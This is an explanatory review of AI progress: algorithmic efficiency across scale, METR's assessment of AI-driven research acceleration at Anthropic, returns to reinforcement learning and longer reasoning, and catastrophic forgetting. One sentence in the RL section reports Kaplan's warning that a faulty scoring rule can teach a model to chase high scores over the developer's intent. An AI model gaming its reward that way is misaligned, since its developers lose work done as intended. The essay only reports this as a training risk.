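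If loss falls slightly faster with compute under a new method than under an old one, the new method's efficiency advantage grows with scale. Suppose reducible loss is proportional to *C*^(−0.10) under the old method and *C*^(−0.15) under the new one, and the two reach the same loss at 10¹⁸ operations. When the new method uses 10²⁰ operations, the old one needs 10 times as many to match it. That factor rises to 100 at 10²² and 1,000 at 10²⁴, even if neither method changes.

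Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to 2023 levels of compute and estimated a 352-fold gain from the Transformer. Correcting Kaplan's advice on how to split compute between model size and text multiplied that gain by 3.7, because following the advice wasted more compute as models grew. The other changes they included multiplied it by only 2.6 in total. The product is about 3,360, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The product is still well short of 22,000, and the team suggests that better data, better tokenizers and many small improvements could explain the rest.

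Toby Ord's view that better algorithms don't change the scaling exponent therefore has at least one important exception. It does fit the other changes since 2017, because removing them as a group didn't noticeably alter the exponent. But the figure of 352 is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million weights, and the team concedes that LSTMs might scale better with more careful tuning. The two main factors still made up most of the gain when the team varied the gap between the exponents by 25%.

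If the finding holds, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a company trains ever-larger models with a method that always needs half the compute of an ordinary Transformer. Its efficiency never improves relative to ordinary Transformers, but it improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, purely because the models are getting bigger. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a shortage of compute could slow algorithmic progress too. Labs would lose part of the benefit of existing methods and could overlook new ones that look unimpressive in small tests.

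Davidson (2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*) thinks this matters less for the figures AI companies calculate themselves. He wants to know whether AI could rapidly improve itself on a fixed stock of chips, which depends on how much new methods help when compute stays constant. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, using better methods. With the old methods, the second model would have taken 10²⁶ operations.

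| Change from 2025 to 2026 | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| More compute, old methods | 3 times |
| New methods, old amount of compute | 2.5 times |
| Both | 10 times |

The separate gains multiply to only 7.5. The remaining factor of 1.33 appears only when the company uses the new methods with more compute, so it depends on both. On a logarithmic scale, methods account for 40% of the total gain if we attribute that factor to compute and 52% if we attribute it to methods.

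Davidson argues that the shared part stays small when a company compares models a few months or a year apart, because compute has had little time to grow, but becomes enormous when researchers compare today's methods with those of 2012. This is a good reason to trust short comparisons over long ones, but he is guessing about how companies measure their progress, and the size of the shared part in his example is made up.

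### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on what drives progress inside a leading lab comes from METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

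METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the calculation. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR says the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

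In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, says that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the unreleased internal models rule that out.

METR guesses that AI's own contribution to research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR saw the internal figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Bigger training runs had been an obvious candidate. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written after Mythos appeared, suggested that Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusually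 large amount, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models. Such a jump would have brought future gains forward without making later ones faster.

Readers can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but it acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

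The division of credit matters in practice. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Progress must be twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold.

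### Did research compute do much of the work?

METR's finding about training compute leaves out the compute that Anthropic spends on experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. He borrows a simple model of research from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

*progress ∝ L^0.55 × E^0.45*

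*L* is research labour, whether by people or AI, and *E* is the compute available for experiments. If AI doubles the amount of labour, staff have twice as many ideas to test, so a sensible company also doubles its compute for testing them. Labour then speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, and compute by a factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37, which together double the rate of progress. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute.

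This calculation shows what a company would have good reason to do, and doesn't use records of how much research compute Anthropic added. It also assumes a steady price for additional compute. If the price rises steeply, a company buys less and AI's share goes up. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary of the post, gives Tadepalli's estimate that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. It also quotes an Anthropic researcher who feels held back only by "ideas & compute", which supports Tadepalli.

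The same model could also support METR's view. It implies that doubling the pace of progress with no extra research compute would take 3.5 times as much labour. In a March 2026 poll by Anthropic, the median member of its research teams estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. That gain would be enough on its own to double the pace, but Anthropic believes the true gain was smaller.

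Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic ran more experiments because AI had made them easy to write, then AI started the acceleration, but much of it would still disappear without the extra compute. Tadepalli therefore favours rules that limit research compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish data on how they divide their compute, which would help settle how much compute contributed.

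### What a controlled test would hold fixed

To measure the returns to scale alone, a lab would have to keep everything else the same: the network's design, the training program, the mix and quality of the text, the tokenizer, the post-training, and the compute each model may use to answer a question. It would train a series of models with increasing compute, enlarging the model and the amount of text together, and give them all the same tests. The exception is the learning rate, which the lab would have to tune for each run because a schedule that suits one run can make another look worse than it should.

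One such series gives the returns for one set of methods. To measure what better methods add, the lab would need a second series using newer methods over the same range of compute. If the gap between the two curves stays constant, the new methods work equally well at any scale. If it widens, part of their benefit depends on scale. The Llama families are a rough public version of this test, with only four models in each.

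Labs have little reason to train a model with last year's methods at this year's scale, since that would be very expensive and produce an inferior model. Davidson's correction requires only training a model with this year's methods at last year's scale, which is cheaper. A lab would also have to report how much compute it used to find the new methods, or the resulting progress would again seem to have required no compute.

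## Do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning bring better returns?

Since 2024, reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning have raised models' scores faster than pretraining had. Developers had spent very little on either before then, so at first they could multiply their spending many times at modest cost. But the returns diminish here too. Each further gain of the same size requires multiplying compute by the same factor, and that factor seems to be larger for RL than for longer reasoning.

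### How the two methods work

RL works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known results or code that must pass tests. The training program has the model write, say, 16 attempts at a problem, including its reasoning. A checker marks each attempt 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. One common method then subtracts the group's average from each mark. If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt scores +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. The program adjusts the model's weights in proportion to these scores, making the tokens in right attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely. Over many thousands of problems, habits that lead to right answers, such as checking a step or trying a second approach, become more common.

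If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. RL therefore needs problems that the model already solves some of the time, and developers have to keep finding harder ones as it improves.

Longer reasoning uses compute after training. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so 20,000 tokens of reasoning take at least ten times as much compute as 2,000. The model can use the extra steps to break a problem into parts or catch mistakes. Developers can also have it make several separate attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and a checker can recognise a right answer, the model finds one 65% of the time with ten attempts and 88% with twenty. Without a checker, developers often take the most common answer, which fails if the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the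 right one.

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, point out that a developer pays for training once but for inference on every query. However, users can save long reasoning for the questions that need it. Several studies that the paper reviews also found that accuracy on mathematics and logic problems fell, or rose and then fell, as the reasoning got longer.

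### How to read the o1 charts

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for school students. One plotted accuracy against the compute used for RL, and the other against the compute used to answer. In both, the points lay close to a straight line. The horizontal axes were logarithmic, so the lines mean that

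*accuracy = a + b × log₁₀ C*

where *C* is compute and *a* and *b* are constants. Each tenfold increase in compute adds *b* percentage points, whether it is the first or the fifth.

OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but Toby Ord's October 2025 essay "How Well Does RL Scale?" worked out that each chart covers roughly a hundredfold increase. Over that range, longer reasoning raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, and more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The table shows what these slopes imply.

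| Use of compute | Gain from 100 times the compute | Gain from one doubling | Compute needed for ten more points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 33 points | 5 points | 4 times |
| Longer reasoning | 60 points | 9 points | 2.2 times |

Gaining thirty points would take about 66 times the compute through RL, compared with ten times through longer reasoning. The trend lines must eventually flatten because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but longer reasoning also brings larger gains when measured by the odds of success. A hundredfold increase in reasoning raised the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, while a hundredfold increase in RL raised them from about 1:2 to about 2:1, a factor of four. RL would need another hundredfold increase, for a total of 10,000 times the compute, to match the gain from reasoning.

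These figures come from one model and one exam. The two methods also depend on each other, since RL teaches a model to use a long chain of reasoning well. Some of the value of RL therefore shows up in the chart for reasoning.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Pretraining loss doesn't measure any of these gains. Kaplan's December 2026 article compares models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's program and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own, so points on the two indexes are not exactly equivalent. The losses and Anthropic's scores in the table come from 机器之心's report on the article. The last column gives Epoch AI's public scores for the same models.

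| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 142 |

Losses can be compared only between models from the same company. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index and 18 points higher on the public one. An 18-point gain corresponds to a time horizon about twelve times as long, at the rough rate of five ECI points per doubling. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 9 to 12 points below it. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

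This doesn't make pretraining unimportant. GPT-4.5 scores about ten points above GPT-4o, and the drop in loss probably accounts for much of that.

The comparison also combines the effect of RL with that of everything else after pretraining, including fine-tuning on good answers and the longer reasoning that o1 and o3 use during the tests. Claude 3.6 Sonnet gained about three points over its predecessor without being a reasoning model. Neither company has published how much RL compute these models used, so the table shows that the later stages add a great deal of ability but not how much compute that took.

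The pattern continued in 2026. Claude Fable 5, released in June, had a loss of 0.250 and scored 169.9 on Anthropic's index. Fable 5.1, released in August, had a loss of 0.248 and scored 174.6. The score rose by almost five points in about two months while the loss hardly changed, which suggests that there were still easy improvements to be made in training after pretraining.

### The faster trend since 2024

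Epoch AI fitted separate trend lines to the reasoning models that set a new ECI record on release and to the earlier record-setters that were not reasoning models. The record rose by about 14 points a year among reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and by about 6 points a year among the others, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

The reasoning line also starts higher. In September 2024 it was nearly 5 points above the old line, which is roughly nine months of progress at the old pace. If the old line had continued to June 2026, it would have reached about 144, while the reasoning line reached 162. The higher start accounts for about a quarter of that 18-point difference, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest.

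An earlier report, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), tested whether the change was real. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each predicted the following months. For ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictor overall used separate lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the researchers could not determine a precise growth rate.

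A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working machine-learning code without outside tools. The researchers suggest that developers have not focused RL on such tasks. However, the researchers had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where RL works best. Their results are similar partly because they test similar skills, so they are weaker evidence of general acceleration than three unrelated tests would be.

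The date of the change is also uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data going back to December 2021, found that progress sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. The same analysis found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. Fitted dates can easily be several months off when records are this sparse, but if April is right, something other than reasoning models began the acceleration.

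### One speed-up per lab

The industry's trend combines those of several companies, which did not all speed up at once. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread with comments up to late 2026, breaks the trend down by lab. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, which put its models ahead of everyone else's, so for a while the industry's trend was OpenAI's. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025, and the company caught up.

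The public scores broadly fit this account. OpenAI's models gained about 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and about 16 a year from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic's gained 12 or 13 a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.1, and about 22 a year from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5. Other endpoints would give somewhat different rates.

OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, so the frontier did not double its speed twice. Anthropic may simply have sped up because of large-scale RL, nostalgebraist suggests, which arrived there a year later than at OpenAI. METR guessed that AI's help with research explained most of Anthropic's speed-up. Nobody explains OpenAI's 2024 speed-up that way, because coding agents were not good enough then, so a lab's pace can double without such help.

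This explanation has two problems. First, Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its trend changed. The later change would have to come from large-scale RL, and Anthropic has not published how its spending on RL grew. Second, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. This weakens the case for RL but doesn't rule it out, since a company can move a growing share of a steadily rising budget into RL.

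The shape of Anthropic's curve is also open to dispute. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that it fits a jump with the Mythos model followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A larger pretrained model could have produced the jump, in which case less of the improvement would be due to RL and AI assistance combined.

### Why RL was cheap at first

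Ord's main argument is that the gains from RL took little extra compute because RL was a tiny part of the training budget. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and a developer increases RL compute tenfold three times. If the o1 trend line held throughout, each tenfold increase would add the same number of points.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
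| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

The first step barely raises the total cost of training, while the third multiplies it by 5.5. By mid-2025 at least one company had reached the expensive steps, since Elon Musk's xAI indicated that it had used about as much compute for RL on Grok 4 as for pretraining. Ord estimated that RL compute would have to grow about a millionfold to improve a model as much as a hundredfold increase in pretraining does. He concluded that scaling up RL was close to its limit and that further progress would rely more on longer reasoning, which users pay for each time they run the model.

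He has also explained why RL might be so inefficient. In pretraining, the model gets a correction on every token, but in RL it may write 10,000 tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information.

The million-fold figure is much less certain than the arithmetic in the table. It combines the slope of a single chart with rough estimates of how inference compute trades off against pretraining, and it assumes that RL methods don't improve on those used for o1. The equal-loss comparisons are hard to reconcile with such a pessimistic figure. o3 gained far more over GPT-4o than GPT-4.5 did, even though GPT-4.5 used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. But much of o3's advantage comes from longer reasoning, as Ord would expect.

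### Where RL levels off

The most systematic public experiments on RL come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues at Meta and several universities, in "The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" (2025). They used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs), mostly to train a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems. As training went on, they measured its success rate on similar problems that they had held back. The success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

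*R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)*

*R₀* is the starting success rate, *A* is the ceiling the run approaches, *C* is the RL compute used so far, and *C_mid* is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. *B* sets how sharply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 30%, its ceiling is 60%, *B* is 1 and the midpoint is 10,000 GPU-hours. Successive doublings from 2,500 GPU-hours take it from 36% to 40%, 45%, 50%, 54%, 57% and 58%. The first four doublings each add four or five points and would look like a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but the last adds less than two. The lines in OpenAI's o1 charts may be the middle section of such a curve.

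The team compared many variations of the training method. Some, such as changes to how the program averages its corrections over an attempt, mainly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. Others changed the ceiling itself, and doing one part of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised it from about 52% to 61%. The team combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and trained a model with it for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of that run predicted the second half well.

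This makes RL predictable, as pretraining had been since 2020, but each run is predicted to level off. Training for longer won't fix a run with a low ceiling. However, the ceiling depends on the model, the method and the set of problems. When the team applied the recipe to a larger model, the ceiling was higher, and the larger model overtook the smaller one's final result with a sixth of the RL compute. Better pretraining can therefore raise the returns to RL. A developer can also move on to harder problems, if it has them and can grade the answers reliably.

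Scoring tasks reliably is also difficult. According to 机器之心, Anthropic trains its models on thousands of RL environments, which are sets of tasks with rules for scoring them. Kaplan warns that a scoring mistake in even one environment can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing what the developer wanted, and that training harder makes this worse.

### Do larger reasoning models do better?

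Laber and colleagues tested how ability grows with size among models that already reason. They used five DeepSeek models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, that had learned to reason by imitating a larger model's output. They gave each model simple problems of adjustable length, such as adding a list of numbers or deciding whether a string of brackets closes properly. The lists ran from 2 to 500 items, with 100 problems at each length.

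Each model's success rate fell roughly exponentially as tasks got longer. The team described the decline by its characteristic length, the increase in task length over which the success rate falls 63% of the way to its eventual floor. For addition, this was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. It grew as model size to the power 0.69 (95% credible interval 0.53 to 0.85), so doubling the number of weights made it about 1.61 times as long. The exponent was also below one on the other tasks.

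Doubling model size gives 61% more length, a large return next to the 5% fall in loss that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020 for the same change. The paper presents this as diminishing returns, which is literally correct because the length does not double. The result fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that larger models carry out long calculations much better even when they hardly differ on single steps.

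The finding about efficiency is less favourable to scaling. Larger models used about as many tokens as smaller ones when they got a problem right, so a model twice the size needed about twice as much compute per correct answer. The study provides little evidence about returns to RL, because it compared models only by number of weights. The models also came from two pretrained families, so they differed in more than size.

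### A one-time gain or a lasting rate?

The record rose by 13.4 points in the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, or almost 15 points a year in both periods. If the gain in late 2024 had been a one-time jump, progress would have then returned to its old pace.

Newer scores fit the same line. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's line, extended beyond the data it was fitted to, passes 166 in late September 2026. The comparison is accurate to about a point, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161 in the data used to fit the line and 162 in the newer scores. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change to the index's statistical method on November 4, which complicates comparisons across that date. Progress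 is uneven across subjects. GPT-6 Astra's 170 in mathematics is a record, but its 164 in software engineering is below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

Two years of progress at a steady pace could still be part of a temporary speedup, which would look permanent while RL compute was growing rapidly. If each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points, a lab that increases it a hundredfold every year gains two such steps a year. Once RL takes up most of the training budget, RL compute can't grow faster than the budget. If the budget grows fourfold a year, the lab gains only 0.6 of a step a year, a drop of 70%.

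On Ord's account, the slowdown should have begun soon after Grok 4 in mid-2025, but the index shows no slowdown up to the autumn of 2026. This doesn't show that returns to RL held up, because methods also improved and OpenAI's pretraining loss started falling quickly again in early 2026. Anthropic also sped up later than OpenAI, possibly because it expanded RL later. The index may well have risen steadily because new temporary gains arrived as earlier ones faded.

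Longer reasoning alone now seems to give models a modest lead. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more compute per answer, and Epoch AI has scored several of them.

| Model | Standard version | Pro version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

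Three points are about two and a half months of progress at the current rate. OpenAI charged ten times as much for o3-pro as for o3, though their scores differed by well under the margin of error. The gap has widened in newer models, which may mean they make better use of extra compute, but the uncertainty in each score is about as large as the biggest gap. The standard versions already reason at length, so these figures measure only the gain from additional reasoning, not the much larger gain from reasoning at all.

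Anthropic's newest figures suggest faster progress. Its internal models rose from 175.8 in August to 186.3 in November 2026 on its own index, according to 机器之心. Their pretraining loss also fell, from 0.238 to 0.225, so better prediction probably produced part of the gain. The August model and Claude Fable 5.2 make a clearer comparison because their losses are almost the same, 0.238 and 0.237. Fable 5.2 scores 179.4, and most of its 3.6-point lead must come from what Anthropic did after pretraining. If such gaps between models of equal loss shrink over the next year while labs keep spending more on RL, Ord's limit will have been reached, even if the overall index keeps rising.

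## Why does learning something new erase something old?

A neural network forgets because new training changes weights that its old knowledge depends on, and the training error covers only the current examples. Pretraining mostly avoids this problem because developers shuffle the text, so the model trains on a mix of law, cooking and computer code. The problem arises when they train it on one kind of material and then on another. If the new examples are all code, the model can get worse at cooking without any rise in the training error.

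### A network with two weights

A network with two weights, *w₁* and *w₂*, is enough to show the effect. Its output is *w₁x₁ + w₂x₂*, where *x₁* and *x₂* are the inputs. Task A asks for an output of 1 when the input is (1, 1). Task B asks for 0 when the input is (1, 0). At each step the training program changes each weight by

*Δwᵢ = −η × (output − target) × xᵢ*

where *η* is the learning rate. A weight whose input is zero doesn't change.

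The weights start at (0, 0). Training on A raises both equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5). Training on B alone then lowers *w₁* to 0 and leaves *w₂* at 0.5. The network now answers B correctly, but its answer to A has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

The model can do both tasks. With weights (0, 1), it correctly outputs 1 on A and 0 on B. Training on both tasks together ends at these weights because no others bring the combined error to zero. Training on B alone ended at (0, 0.5) because B's error doesn't depend on *w₂*, so *w₂* stayed at 0.5.

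Going back and forth between the tasks also works, though slowly.

| Latest training | *w₁* | *w₂* | Answer to A (should be 1) | Answer to B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A again | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| B again | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| A a third time | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.125 |
| B a third time | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 |

Each round halves the remaining damage to A, and after ten rounds the answer is off by less than 0.001.

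Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, proved that larger versions of this simple linear network behave the same way. Training on one task moves the weights to the nearest point that solves that task. If some setting of the weights solves every task, these moves never take the network further from it, and forgetting shrinks towards zero when the tasks are repeated in a cycle. When each task comes only once, however, the team constructed sequences in which forgetting was close to the maximum possible.

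Forgetting also depends on how similar the tasks are. If we draw the two inputs as arrows with an angle *θ* between them, the error on A after a single pass from A to B is proportional to sin *θ* × cos *θ*. The error is zero at 90°, where the tasks don't interact, and at 0°, where the second task repeats the first. It peaks at 45°, which is the angle between (1, 1) and (1, 0), so the example above is the worst case for a single pass. Evron and colleagues found that intermediate angles also cause the most forgetting in larger linear models, but that after many repetitions nearly identical tasks leave the most forgetting, because each round corrects so little.

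### Sums with one, then sums with two

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen brought the problem to wide attention in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes their best-known experiment. McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it got them all right. Then they trained it only on the 17 sums that include a two. Within five rounds of the new training, its accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was zero.

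They also gave a network a memory test that psychologists had used on people. In the test, people learn pairs of words, such as *locomotive–dishtowel*, and then learn new partners for the same first words, such as *locomotive–banana*. After learning the second list, people can still recall more than half of the first. The network lost almost all of the first list before it got a single pair from the second right.

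Limited capacity can't explain the forgetting, because the same network easily learned both lists when McCloskey and Cohen mixed them together. Adding units to the network didn't prevent the forgetting either.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found a similar collapse in networks trained on items one after another and then tested on recognising them. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. Further training could also make them worse at distinguishing the items they had been trained on from items they had not.

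French suggests that the loss was so sudden because the landscape of possible weights contains cliffs, where a small change in the weights ruins what the network knew. He cites an experiment in which tiny changes to a very simple network's starting weights greatly changed how long it took to learn. Researchers had known that new learning would disturb old learning, but they had assumed the disturbance was mild or easy to avoid.

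These early networks were tiny and learned arbitrary facts from random starting weights, so they are a poor guide to how severe the problem is in a large language model. According to French's review, Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington found in 1993 that catastrophic forgetting disappeared if a network had first trained on random samples from a domain with a lot of regular structure. New examples from such a domain resemble the old ones, so learning them requires little change to the weights.

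### What networks gain by sharing weights

Each weight in a neural network contributes to many answers, so changing weights to learn something new can alter old answers. According to French, this sharing causes forgetting but also lets the network generalise to questions it hasn't seen. A lookup table stores each entry separately, so adding one leaves the others intact, but it can't answer a question that isn't in it.

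*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) uses one network to show both the benefit and the drawback. David Rumelhart had designed the network to learn facts about plants and animals, for example that a robin is a bird and can fly. McClelland and his colleagues added one new fact, that a sparrow is a bird, and mixed it in with the old facts during training. The network formed an internal representation of the sparrow similar to those of the robin and the canary. It then correctly attributed to sparrows everything that robins and canaries have in common, although it had not been taught those facts about sparrows.

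Next they taught it that penguins are birds that can swim but can't fly. When they trained it on this alone, the network learned it quickly, but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that can't fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, but those about other birds got much worse. When they mixed the penguin with the old facts, learning took much longer but did very little damage. The old examples kept correcting the network until it represented penguins separately.

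Penguins are difficult because they closely resemble other birds but need a different answer. French thinks the most likely cause of catastrophic forgetting is new inputs that closely resemble old ones but require quite different outputs. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, reach the same conclusion from a mathematical model of features, the patterns that a network detects in its input. In their model, ordinary training doesn't change the old features if the new task uses entirely different ones. Forgetting is worst when a feature counts towards an answer in the old task and against it in the new one.

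A system has to be plastic enough to learn and stable enough to keep what it knows, a tension researchers call the stability–plasticity dilemma. Freezing the weights preserves old knowledge perfectly but prevents learning, while large, fast changes allow learning but erase old knowledge. Many early remedies reduced the overlap between representations of different facts, which lessened forgetting but also weakened generalisation.

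Despite the dilemma, a network can sometimes learn a new fact without losing an old one. In the two-weight example, moving to (0, 1) would have taught the network B without making it worse at A. The training program missed that solution because it had no information about A.

### Why the brain may learn everything twice

McClelland and colleagues used these results to explain a puzzle about human memory. Surgeons removed much of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and some nearby tissue from a patient known as HM. Afterwards he could barely form new memories of events, and he had lost his memories of the weeks and months before the surgery. His intellect and older memories seemed intact. In other patients, the memory loss reached back 15 years or more. Memories therefore seem to depend on the hippocampus at first and gradually become independent of it.

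Experiments on rats support this. When researchers damaged the hippocampus within a day of an experience, the rats performed no better than chance on a test of that memory. When researchers waited longer before damaging it, the rats remembered much more. Simple fading can't explain why the older memories survived better.

According to the theory of complementary learning systems, set out in the 1995 paper, the brain learns in two ways. The hippocampus stores a new experience quickly. It then reactivates the memory many times, and each time the neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, changes its connections a little. Between these repetitions the neocortex also processes other experiences, so it learns old and new material interleaved, as the network did when it learned about penguins without damaging its existing knowledge. If the neocortex learned every experience quickly, each one could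 distort the general knowledge it had built up over years.

Recordings from sleeping rats fit the theory. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 hippocampal neurons at once. Neurons that fired together while a rat explored a place tended to fire together again when it later rested or slept elsewhere, but they had not done so during sleep before the exploration. This shows that the hippocampus reactivates recent patterns. In 1995, the evidence that this reactivation teaches the neocortex was much less direct, and McClelland and colleagues called their account provisional.

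The brain's protection isn't complete. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning*, a study of people learning movements, reports evidence of catastrophic interference under some conditions and apparent immunity under others. Rats can also lose a skill completely. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They took as long to return to 40 seconds as they had taken to switch to 8, as if nothing remained of the first lesson. Rats that had learned both intervals in the same period could switch between them quickly, so the animals evidently had room for both, and the order of the lessons mattered, as it does in networks.

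### Interference, full capacity and lost access

A model may fail at something it used to do because new learning interferes with old, because it has run out of capacity, or because it no longer retrieves knowledge that is still in its weights.

The two-weight network forgot because of interference. The tasks pull shared weights in different directions, and training changes those weights to suit whichever task is present. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) gives the usual mathematical condition for interference, which is that changes that reduce the new task's error would, on average over training, increase the old task's error. Masip and colleagues add that old features can fade even without such a conflict. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, keeps shrinking the features that no current example uses.

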